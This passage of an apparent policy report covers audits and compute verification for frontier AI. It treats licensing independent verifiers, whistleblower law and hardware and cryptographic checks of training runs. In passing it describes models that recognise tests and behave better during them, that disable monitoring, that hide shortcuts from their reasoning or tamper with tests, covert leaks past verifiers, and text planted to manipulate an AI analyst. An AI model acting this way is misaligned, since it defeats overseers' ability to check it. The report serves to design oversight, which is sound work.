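To get a licence, an applicant must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan. The plan covers the applicant's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate.

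The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan proves materially misleading, if the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work, if the IVO loses its independence or breaks the bill's other rules for IVOs, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

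This last ground gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, since staying silent puts its licence at risk. But the threat works only if someone discovers the failure. If lax assessments create a 3% chance each year of an exposed failure, a lax IVO could expect to keep its licence for about 33 years, while a strict one might lose its client next year.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to be careful. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that its wilful misconduct caused, and the victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for immunity is that few organisations would do the work if one mistake could leave them liable for a trillion-dollar disaster. But immunity also removes a threat that helps keep financial auditors careful, so keeping IVOs careful would depend more on the licence and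 on who chooses the IVO.

A very large developer chooses its own IVO, which the bill requires it to "retain" and presumably to pay. The bill forbids result-dependent fees for compliance auditors, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to later regulations on conflicts of interest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One of the better understood pitfalls, thanks to a randomised trial on industrial pollution, is the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks and pays its own auditor.

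Gujarat, a state in western India, requires certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed version of the audit, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

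Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a lenient report or withhold payment for a harsh one. Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

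Under the old system, auditors routinely reported false readings, many of them just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across pollutants, they wrongly recorded about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The plants under the reform had the same legal limits as the others, so the main change was that the regulator was getting more accurate reports about them.

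The FRONTIER Act adopts little of this. It has no random assignment and no central pool. The Under Secretary may order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which could work like Gujarat's repeat measurements, but the Act doesn't require a regular random sample. Revocation after a failure is a crude version of pay for accuracy. The voluntary audits that six companies have promised by the end of 2026 resemble the Gujarat model even less, because the companies pick the auditors.

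The comparison has limits. The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and an AI bill with only one of them might achieve much less than 80%. Also, a second engineer can repeat a chimney reading, but two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, so a disagreement would not prove that either had been lax. A second team can still repeat the factual parts of an assessment, such as a test on the same saved copy of a model or a check that a safeguard was on when the company said it was.

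The conflict of interest may be worse in AI because there are so few clients. If six developers buy nearly all the assessments, an IVO that offends one of them could lose about a sixth of its market, and perhaps more if the others hear about it. Random assignment would fix this at little cost, provided there were at least a few competent IVOs.

### Evaluators whom the state assigns

California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would build on SB 53 and take the choice away from developers. The state would assign embedded evaluators to every frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). AB 1 would reach much smaller companies than the FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments, which apply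 only to companies that spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

An embedded evaluator can see things that nobody thought to report. AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model's catastrophic risks both before using it internally and before releasing it. The evaluator could therefore review the assessment while the company could still change its plans for the model.

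The bill would widen incident reporting to cover loss-of-control episodes like those of summer 2026, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Much of what the public knows about these episodes comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

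Even when the state assigns evaluators, other threats to their independence remain. An evaluator who spends every day with a company's staff may come to see things their way, especially if a job there would pay several times as much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with a similar problem among the inspectors it stations at each power plant. It limits how long they may stay at one site and recovers its costs through fees on the industry, but plants don't choose their inspectors or set their pay. AB 1's evaluators would benefit from the same arrangement and from repeat checks of some of their work.

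Staff may also stop speaking freely to evaluators. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists Attorney General Rob Bonta among the bill's sponsors, and Bonta is suing OpenAI. Engineers there might reasonably wonder whether a remark to a state evaluator would be used in court. The legislature could reduce this worry by keeping evaluators separate from the attorney general's litigation, except in cases of deliberate concealment.

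Mowshowitz says several people at the leading companies have welcomed AB 1 in a personal capacity. He also supports the bill, but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. Federal legislation may be the greater threat to it. The FRONTIER Act would expressly override any state duty to give outside evaluators access to a model or its training data. If Congress passed that act unchanged, California would probably lose its state-assigned evaluators, and the largest companies would choose their own IVOs instead. Newsweek mentions another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

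### Measuring conduct outside the test

An independent auditor can still measure the wrong thing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it, so a laboratory could test the cars properly and still pass them. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

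Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to a few diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation. An IVO could not put the same pressure on a developer, because the FRONTIER Act does not require approval before a release.

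An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it without any help from its developer, as Apollo Research has described, so an honest company may be fooled along with its auditor. Evaluators should compare a model's test results with a random sample of its behaviour in ordinary use, which is much the same remedy as for cars with software that cheats on tests.

Suppose a model never tries to disable its monitoring in 1,000 test runs but does so in 5 of 1,000 ordinary sessions. If it behaved the same way in both settings, with a true rate of 5 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 clean tests would be

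(1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 0.7%.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the evaluator should suspect that the model can tell tests from real work or that the tests are unlike real work. Privacy concerns make customers' sessions harder to sample. The company's internal use raises fewer such concerns and is often where new models first do real work, so it is a sensible place to start sampling.

### What outsiders can miss

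Even records of ordinary behaviour can become misleading. For example, a mistake in training could make a model's written reasoning less informative.

During training, a grading system scores the model's work, and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose a developer penalizes shortcuts, which earn a good score without doing the task properly, but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it in the reasoning.

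Suppose that before the mistake the model took shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentioned 30 of them in its written reasoning. Afterwards it still took 40 but mentioned only 10. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds, when the model had only become less likely to mention them.

A few kinds of record would give an auditor a fair chance of finding such an event:

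- the settings of each training run, with dated changes, showing which parts of the model's output each reward and penalty covered;
- saved copies of the model from before and after each important change;
- a random sample of training episodes that includes both the reasoning and the actions, in a form that nobody can edit later;
- a count of shortcuts that does not depend on the reasoning, for instance from a program that checks whether the model tampered with the tests it had to pass.

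The independent count matters most. If it holds steady while admitted shortcuts fall sharply, something has probably gone wrong with the reasoning. The auditor can look for a cause in the settings and test the saved copies to see when the change began. Reading through the settings without such a clue would be much less effective, because a large training run has so many that a misapplied penalty is easy to overlook.

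The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO ask for all of this, but a developer can only provide records it has kept. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. It has no similar rule for training records, so a developer could delete them as a matter of routine before an assessment began. The Under Secretary could add such a rule to the minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. An auditor would also need some way to tell that the records were genuine, which is a separate technical problem.

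The bill probably would not require a developer that found such an error to report it as an incident, because unmentioned shortcuts in training would seldom show the materially greater catastrophic risk needed to trigger a report. Without a required report, the public would learn of the error only if the developer chose to publish it.

Regulators should be careful not to punish developers for disclosing their own training errors. American aviation offers a useful precedent. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system for training errors would probably reveal more of them than a threat of fines.

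### Whistleblowers

The engineers who run the training are best placed to notice a misapplied penalty, but SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover them. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a safety team, but it may well exclude an engineer who maintains the training software or a finance manager who sees a safety budget disappear.

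A covered employee may report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

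California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, which partly answers critics who say SB 53 protects too few people. SB 53 adds most for dangers that break no law, and there may be many of those when each company writes its own safety plan. An engineer outside the safety team who sees such a danger has much weaker protection.

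Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. Companies often use contractors to test models and review their outputs, so some of the first people to see dangerous behaviour have the least protection if they report it.

The number of protected people affects the chance of detection. Imagine that 20 people know about a concealed danger, and that each would independently report it with a probability of 5% if protected and 1% if not. If the law protects all 20, the chance that at least one comes forward is

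1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If it protects only four of them, the chance is

1 − (0.95^4 × 0.99^16) ≈ 31%.

The probabilities are invented, and colleagues do influence one another. But if protection makes each person substantially more likely to report, extending it to the whole staff could roughly double the chance of detection without adding inspectors.

The case for limiting whistleblower protection to the safety team seems weak. The one argument for it is that developers have secrets worth protecting, and wider coverage would let more people disclose them because of a mistaken fear. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to newspapers or rivals, so wider coverage would pose little risk to legitimate secrets.

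European law is broader. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, and those rules protect contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. But they concern breaches of the law, so reports of a danger that violates no rule may again fall outside them.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. It would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including employees, could report a critical safety incident, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from dismissing an employee who used it. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The bill would override state law on what developers must disclose, but California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they concern what employees disclose. If the override made most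 of SB 53 unenforceable, though, employees would have fewer violations to report. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protection in California. A separate federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people whose wealth is tied up in their employer's shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same formula would do little under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share of that maximum, $300,000, could be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year. A reward scheme for AI would need either larger penalties or a fixed award from public funds.

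## Checking what declared AI computers are doing

An auditor who obtains a developer's training records needs a way to tell whether they are genuine. Inspecting the computers helps little, because the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work. The developer could settle this by handing over its code, data and model weights, but those are its most valuable secrets.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a verifier check a computation while learning almost nothing else about it. In most of their designs, the developer commits to a detailed record before it knows which parts the verifier will check. These methods apply only to computers the verifier knows about, so they don't address hidden data centres.

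### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential plan for catching large training runs that break a rule. (Chinchilla was a large language model from 2022.) Shavit assumed that a developer would cheat only if it could still appear compliant. The plan has five steps.

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It then computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. The developer keeps the copy and the chip keeps the hash.
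2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved along the way). It gives the verifier only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inside a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust, the verifier re-executes a few segments of the transcript. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and sees whether it ends up close to the next checkpoint.
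5. If the transcript holds up, programs in the same cluster check whether the training it describes broke a rule.

The number of inspections can be surprisingly small. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP over a year. At the chips' full theoretical speed, it would need about 4,000 of them, or 4%. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from any given month. About 3.8% of all the chips would then hold evidence, and 60 random inspections over the year would find some with a probability of

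1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%.

The protocol is a way to police the very largest training runs. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only about ten chips, and catching it would take some 24,000 inspections a year. Shavit's guarantee also covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run shows a model still within the limit.

Shavit left several problems open. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt.

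Forged transcripts may be the hardest problem. A developer might construct a false but plausible training history that leads to the right weights, and researchers had already found ways to fool proof-of-learning, the earlier method that Shavit adapted. Safeguards include starting every run from random weights that a known formula generates, and making the developer commit to its settings and data before training begins. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, much of the data does not exist in advance, so the developer cannot commit to it. This limitation matters more than it did in 2023 because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

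### Where to collect the evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification. Three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three use equipment: security features inside chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters.

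Each approach could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a developer would have to defeat all of them at once. But in 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could probably get around the technical approaches until research had advanced a good deal. The field is still small. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to the organisers' summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

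The table sets out the main technical methods, including two that analyse evidence after something else has collected it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, weights and operation counts inside the chip | A signed statement or a hash | The chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware |
| Separate processor attached to the chip | Everything entering or leaving the chip | A receipt for each job | The processor and its tamper-proof case |
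| Network tap | Traffic on the data centre's cables | Hashes of the traffic | Simple optical parts, and guards who keep other routes closed |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use and similar readings | An estimate of total computing | The sensors and the method of interpreting them |
| Re-execution | A sample of the developer's records | A match or a mismatch | A sealed facility |
| Cryptographic proof | Secret weights, on the developer's own machines | A proof that a stated result is correct | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

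Features built into chips allow the closest monitoring of computation, and some are already on sale. Nvidia's H100 can sign a statement about the firmware it is running, using a key built in by the manufacturer. But Ansari (2026), who reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judged such features better suited to checking a single chip than a training run across thousands. The H100 also has counters that track its operations. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter computing but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

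A purpose-built meter would be harder to fool. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 tiny security circuits, calculated to take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Nobody has built a working prototype or measured how much it would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts on-chip weight logging, the first step of Shavit's protocol, one to five years away.

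A separate device would concentrate the security in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor that would monitor each chip's work and issue receipts for it. With enough receipts, a developer could show that none of its jobs formed part of a forbidden training run and that together they used the data centre's whole capacity, leaving none for a secret run. The proposal's term for this is compute accounting. Ansari also puts this design in the research stage and notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

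### Taps on the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a data centre without changing the chips. This helps because a developer gains little from a secret computation if it cannot get the results out.

They would place a gateway device on every link to the outside world. Network traffic travels in small packets, each with a header that works rather like the address on an envelope. The gateway overwrites the parts of the header that a sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the headers nor the timing can carry a hidden message. It hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.

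The developer has to store the contents. Months later, the verifier may pick a hash and ask the developer to explain it. The developer then delivers the matching traffic to a sealed facility, which runs the model again on the same prompts and checks that the answers produce the same hash.

Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The gateway overwrites the headers with random numbers that nobody could have chosen to carry a message. To produce them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the developer a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier can use a splitter to check the developer's equipment in the same way.

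So far this is a design supported by calculations. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Even in a very wasteful storage format, a year of its output would fill about 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The hardware is less certain, because their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second and this data centre would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. Commercial network equipment already does similar jobs at very high speeds, but nobody has built the combined device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

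The biggest remaining weakness is in the model's answers. Re-execution does not always reproduce an answer exactly, and a developer could hide information in any small differences that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the developer controls every answer. The other leaks they estimate are far smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, could leak roughly one kilobit a day.

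The design also suits inference better than training. When a model answers a customer, the question and answer cross the boundary, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that to monitor training this way, a verifier would have to put the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap its internal links, which carry far more data.

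### How many records to check

No verifier could afford to repeat all of a developer's work, and fortunately it doesn't need to. Suppose a share f of the recorded segments is false and the verifier re-executes n of them at random. Each choice misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so all n choices miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

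| Segments checked (n) | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction f of records contain violations, inspectors need to check about 3/f records at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,000 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a million. Sampling is therefore a smaller burden, relative to size, for the largest developers.

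Smaller segments also reduce the computing needed for checks. If a training run consists of 30,000 equal segments, re-executing 300 of them takes about 1% as much computing as the run itself. If it consists of 3,000, re-executing 300 takes about 10%. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

But smaller segments require more checkpoints. If each checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes, 30,000 of them fill 300 petabytes. At the hard-drive price Cankaya and colleagues assume, this storage would cost about €5.4 million, which is affordable for a frontier developer but not trivial. *SciCheck* (2026), a protocol for verifying scientific training runs, reduces the storage needed by drawing its sample during training. At the end of each epoch (a full pass through the training data), the developer commits to its checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier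 will check, and deletes the checkpoints not needed for those segments. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only about once, so the protocol would need an interval shorter than an epoch for them.

The formula makes some demanding assumptions, most importantly that the record is complete. If a secret job was never recorded, the verifier could check every segment and find nothing wrong. Sampling therefore needs a tap, a chip log or some form of compute accounting to show that nothing is missing.

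The developer must also finalize the record before anyone can predict which segments will be checked. *SciCheck* stores a hash of the checkpoints on a public ledger, then chooses the segments using a number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block.

Another assumption is that re-executing a false segment always exposes it. If re-execution works only half the time, f is effectively halved, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation instead of 95%. Random checking also requires the violation to be reasonably common. A single forbidden experiment might account for one record in a million, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about three million checks.

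The same arithmetic applies to false alarms against an honest developer. If a true record has a 0.1% chance of failing to match because of a hardware fault or a bug, an audit of 3,000 records has a 95% chance of producing at least one. A verifier that wants to detect rare violations therefore needs re-execution to be extremely reliable.

### Getting the same answer twice

Two runs of the same model can give different results even if nobody cheats, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, it adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result, 1,004, back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together.

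This makes the differences look random, but they mostly aren't. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard inference software gave identical results, down to the last bit, when all the relevant conditions were the same. A developer would have to record five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how it divided the work among chips;
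- the software versions;
- the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is one number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching to a different routine solved the problem for one of them.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In one test on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier might therefore be able to check a developer's work without needing to own or trust the same kind of chip.

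Auditing appears to take little computing. In Cankaya's example, an audit of 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would have about a 96% chance of detecting a false share of 0.1%. The audit takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind a day's traffic at OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Allowing for slow emulation, about 30 server processors could do one such audit a day.

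Other remedies change how the developer runs its model. An earlier method made results independent of batch size but reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 20%. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports a much smaller slowdown for its V4 models. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order and on any machine, but the developer has to convert its model to that form. Recording the batch size seems better for most developers because it lets them keep their existing software.

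Training is harder to reproduce exactly than inference, which is all Cankaya tested. Training software more often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. More predictable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek already uses them. Until they are standard, a verifier can accept results that are close enough.

Checkers must choose carefully how far a re-executed result may differ from the declared one. *SciCheck* compares this difference with the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 100 units and re-execution ends 1 unit away from the declared result, the error is 1%. The same 1 unit would be far more suspicious if the weights had moved by only 2. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for customers who pay someone else to train a model, sets the permitted error in advance from experiments. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training, and the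 contractor gets paid only if all of them pass. As with other checks, a stricter limit causes more false alarms.

### The sealed facility

The computers used for re-execution need access to the real data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a data centre, trusted by both sides, that receives the whole training transcript. The verifier could rerun parts of the training there to check almost any property of the run, including the model's design, settings and data.

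It is hard to build a computer that two suspicious parties both trust, because a chip manufacturer can hide a flaw that even an electron microscope would probably miss. In the system overview, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests using at least three small clusters inside the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. The clusters come from different suppliers and receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the facility unless the clusters' outputs match.

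Even then, the fast chips that repeat the work might be compromised. Cankaya proposes putting a much simpler device in charge of them. The device gives them the inputs but withholds the developer's declared result, so they can match it only by doing the computation.

The overview is a working draft that invites experts to find its mistakes. It aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Nobody has yet built the system to see whether these goals are realistic.

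### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a sealed facility. It lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For instance, the developer could prove that a model with certain secret weights produced a given answer to a given question. The secret data never leaves the developer's machines, and the verifier only needs to check the proof.

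Proofs of inference take a lot of computation, but proving only a sample of requests may make them practical. According to Cankaya's overview, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya estimates that if a fleet of 200,000 chips set aside 100 to produce proofs, they would complete about 11,000 a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same confidence would require about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, if the computation needed for each proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far.

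These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally don't, so the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the customer's result. Reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains an unsolved problem.

Proving a whole training run is much further off. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition model. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

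Proving takes less time if the developer trains only a small add-on to an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step then takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on, and that the verifier can check each proof in about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would still take the developer two to four days.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how the finished model scored on a test. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check the result in less than half a second. These timings are for separate components on short texts of 512 tokens, so a complete proof might take longer.

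This kind of proof would stop a developer from adjusting its model to fit the test questions or making up the score. It would not show what data or how much computing went into the model, so it could not verify compliance with a compute threshold. The auditor would also need evidence that the developer was using the weights it had committed to, which a tap and some re-execution could supply. A model that recognises tests could still behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

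### Training, inference and power readings

Some rules depend on how the chips are used. For example, a developer might be allowed to run its current model for customers but not to train a larger one.

Automatic classifiers can infer what a computer is doing from signs such as its power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari reports that they have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against a developer trying to disguise its work. Even at 95% accuracy, most alarms could be false if violations are rare.

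Power meters are convenient because data centres already use them. They can show that a large cluster is busy, but a climate simulation may use as much electricity as a training run. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms about training. A regulator could not tell from power readings alone whether a penalty was justified.

Combining power readings with declared jobs is more promising, though the margin of error is again large. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s declares a training run that used 35% of the chips' theoretical speed. If an efficient version would have reached 40%, the developer could have done the same work in seven-eighths of the time and might have used the remaining eighth for undeclared work. An eighth of the cluster's time is equivalent to 12,500 chips, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in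 about eight months. But the lower figure may also mean only that the developer's software is a bit slow. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job should run as an open research problem.

Verifiers should use classifiers and meters to decide where to look. After an odd reading one night, the verifier could take extra samples of that night's records. If the developer declared the work as inference, re-running it should reproduce the recorded answers, and the recorded times and batch sizes should account for most of what the chips were doing.

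AI models could help examine the evidence. Cankaya's overview mentions a demonstration in which a language model used data on power, memory and temperature to classify a job as training or inference. Such a model could run inside the sealed facility, read confidential material and report only its conclusion. But someone could plant text in the records to manipulate it, so the model would need adversarial testing before anyone relied on it.

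A failed check doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya notes that the cause might be a false record, a random memory error or a fault in the verifier's own software. The arrangement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but a cheater will take advantage if it readily accepts technical excuses. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last. The first could be as simple as repeating the calculation on another machine.

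### Protecting secrets from the verifier

Verification equipment could be used to steal from developers. Hashes give good protection only if each one covers enough data. If a hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and read the developer's output by looking up each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that someone with a specialised chip could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

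Audit results also reveal information to the verifier. A pass or a fail conveys at most one bit, so 3,000 verdicts convey at most 375 bytes, which is tiny next to a one-terabyte model. Cankaya nevertheless warns that leaking even a few bits could matter, because the machines in the sealed facility handle weights, training data and customers' conversations. A verifier free to ask any question might learn something valuable from a single yes or no.

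The developer and the verifier should therefore agree beforehand on the questions and the form of the answers. In Cankaya's design, the developer receives a copy of every result and controls when it is sent, so the verifier's device cannot use the timing to send a message. The device could still signal by failing on purpose, so the parties also set a limit on the number of faults and investigate if the device exceeds it.

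If every data centre has its own facility, confidential data never has to leave the site, but there are more facilities to guard. A single shared facility is easier to guard but requires a secure way to move the data there.

The network tap also puts customers' privacy at risk, because it works only if the developer keeps everything its models send out, perhaps for a year. Such an archive would attract hackers, and it might conflict with promises to delete customers' conversations. The verifier could reduce the risk by choosing its samples every week and letting the developer delete the rest, much as *SciCheck* does with checkpoints. But the verifier could not then re-examine the deleted records when it has better software, which Cankaya sees as one of the advantages of keeping old records. A short retention period still seems better for customers' conversations. Training records contain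 less private customer information, so developers could reasonably keep them for longer.

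## Tracking chips and finding undeclared computers

Re-execution and network taps work only on computers that the verifier knows about. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, declares 90,000 and hides the rest. The verifier could confirm that every job on the declared chips was lawful and still miss a 10^26 FLOP training run, which the 10,000 hidden chips could finish in under ten months.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verifier's task into three problems:

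- preventing escape, so that no monitored facility breaks the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip that matters goes to a monitored facility;
- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips outside monitored facilities come under monitoring too.

A comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements found that most of the effort had gone into keeping new chips from escaping monitoring. Success would make the search for old chips much easier. If no new chip could reach an unmonitored site, the verifier would need to look for hidden chips only once, when the rules took effect, rather than continuing to search as more chips leaked out.

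### Registering chips at the source

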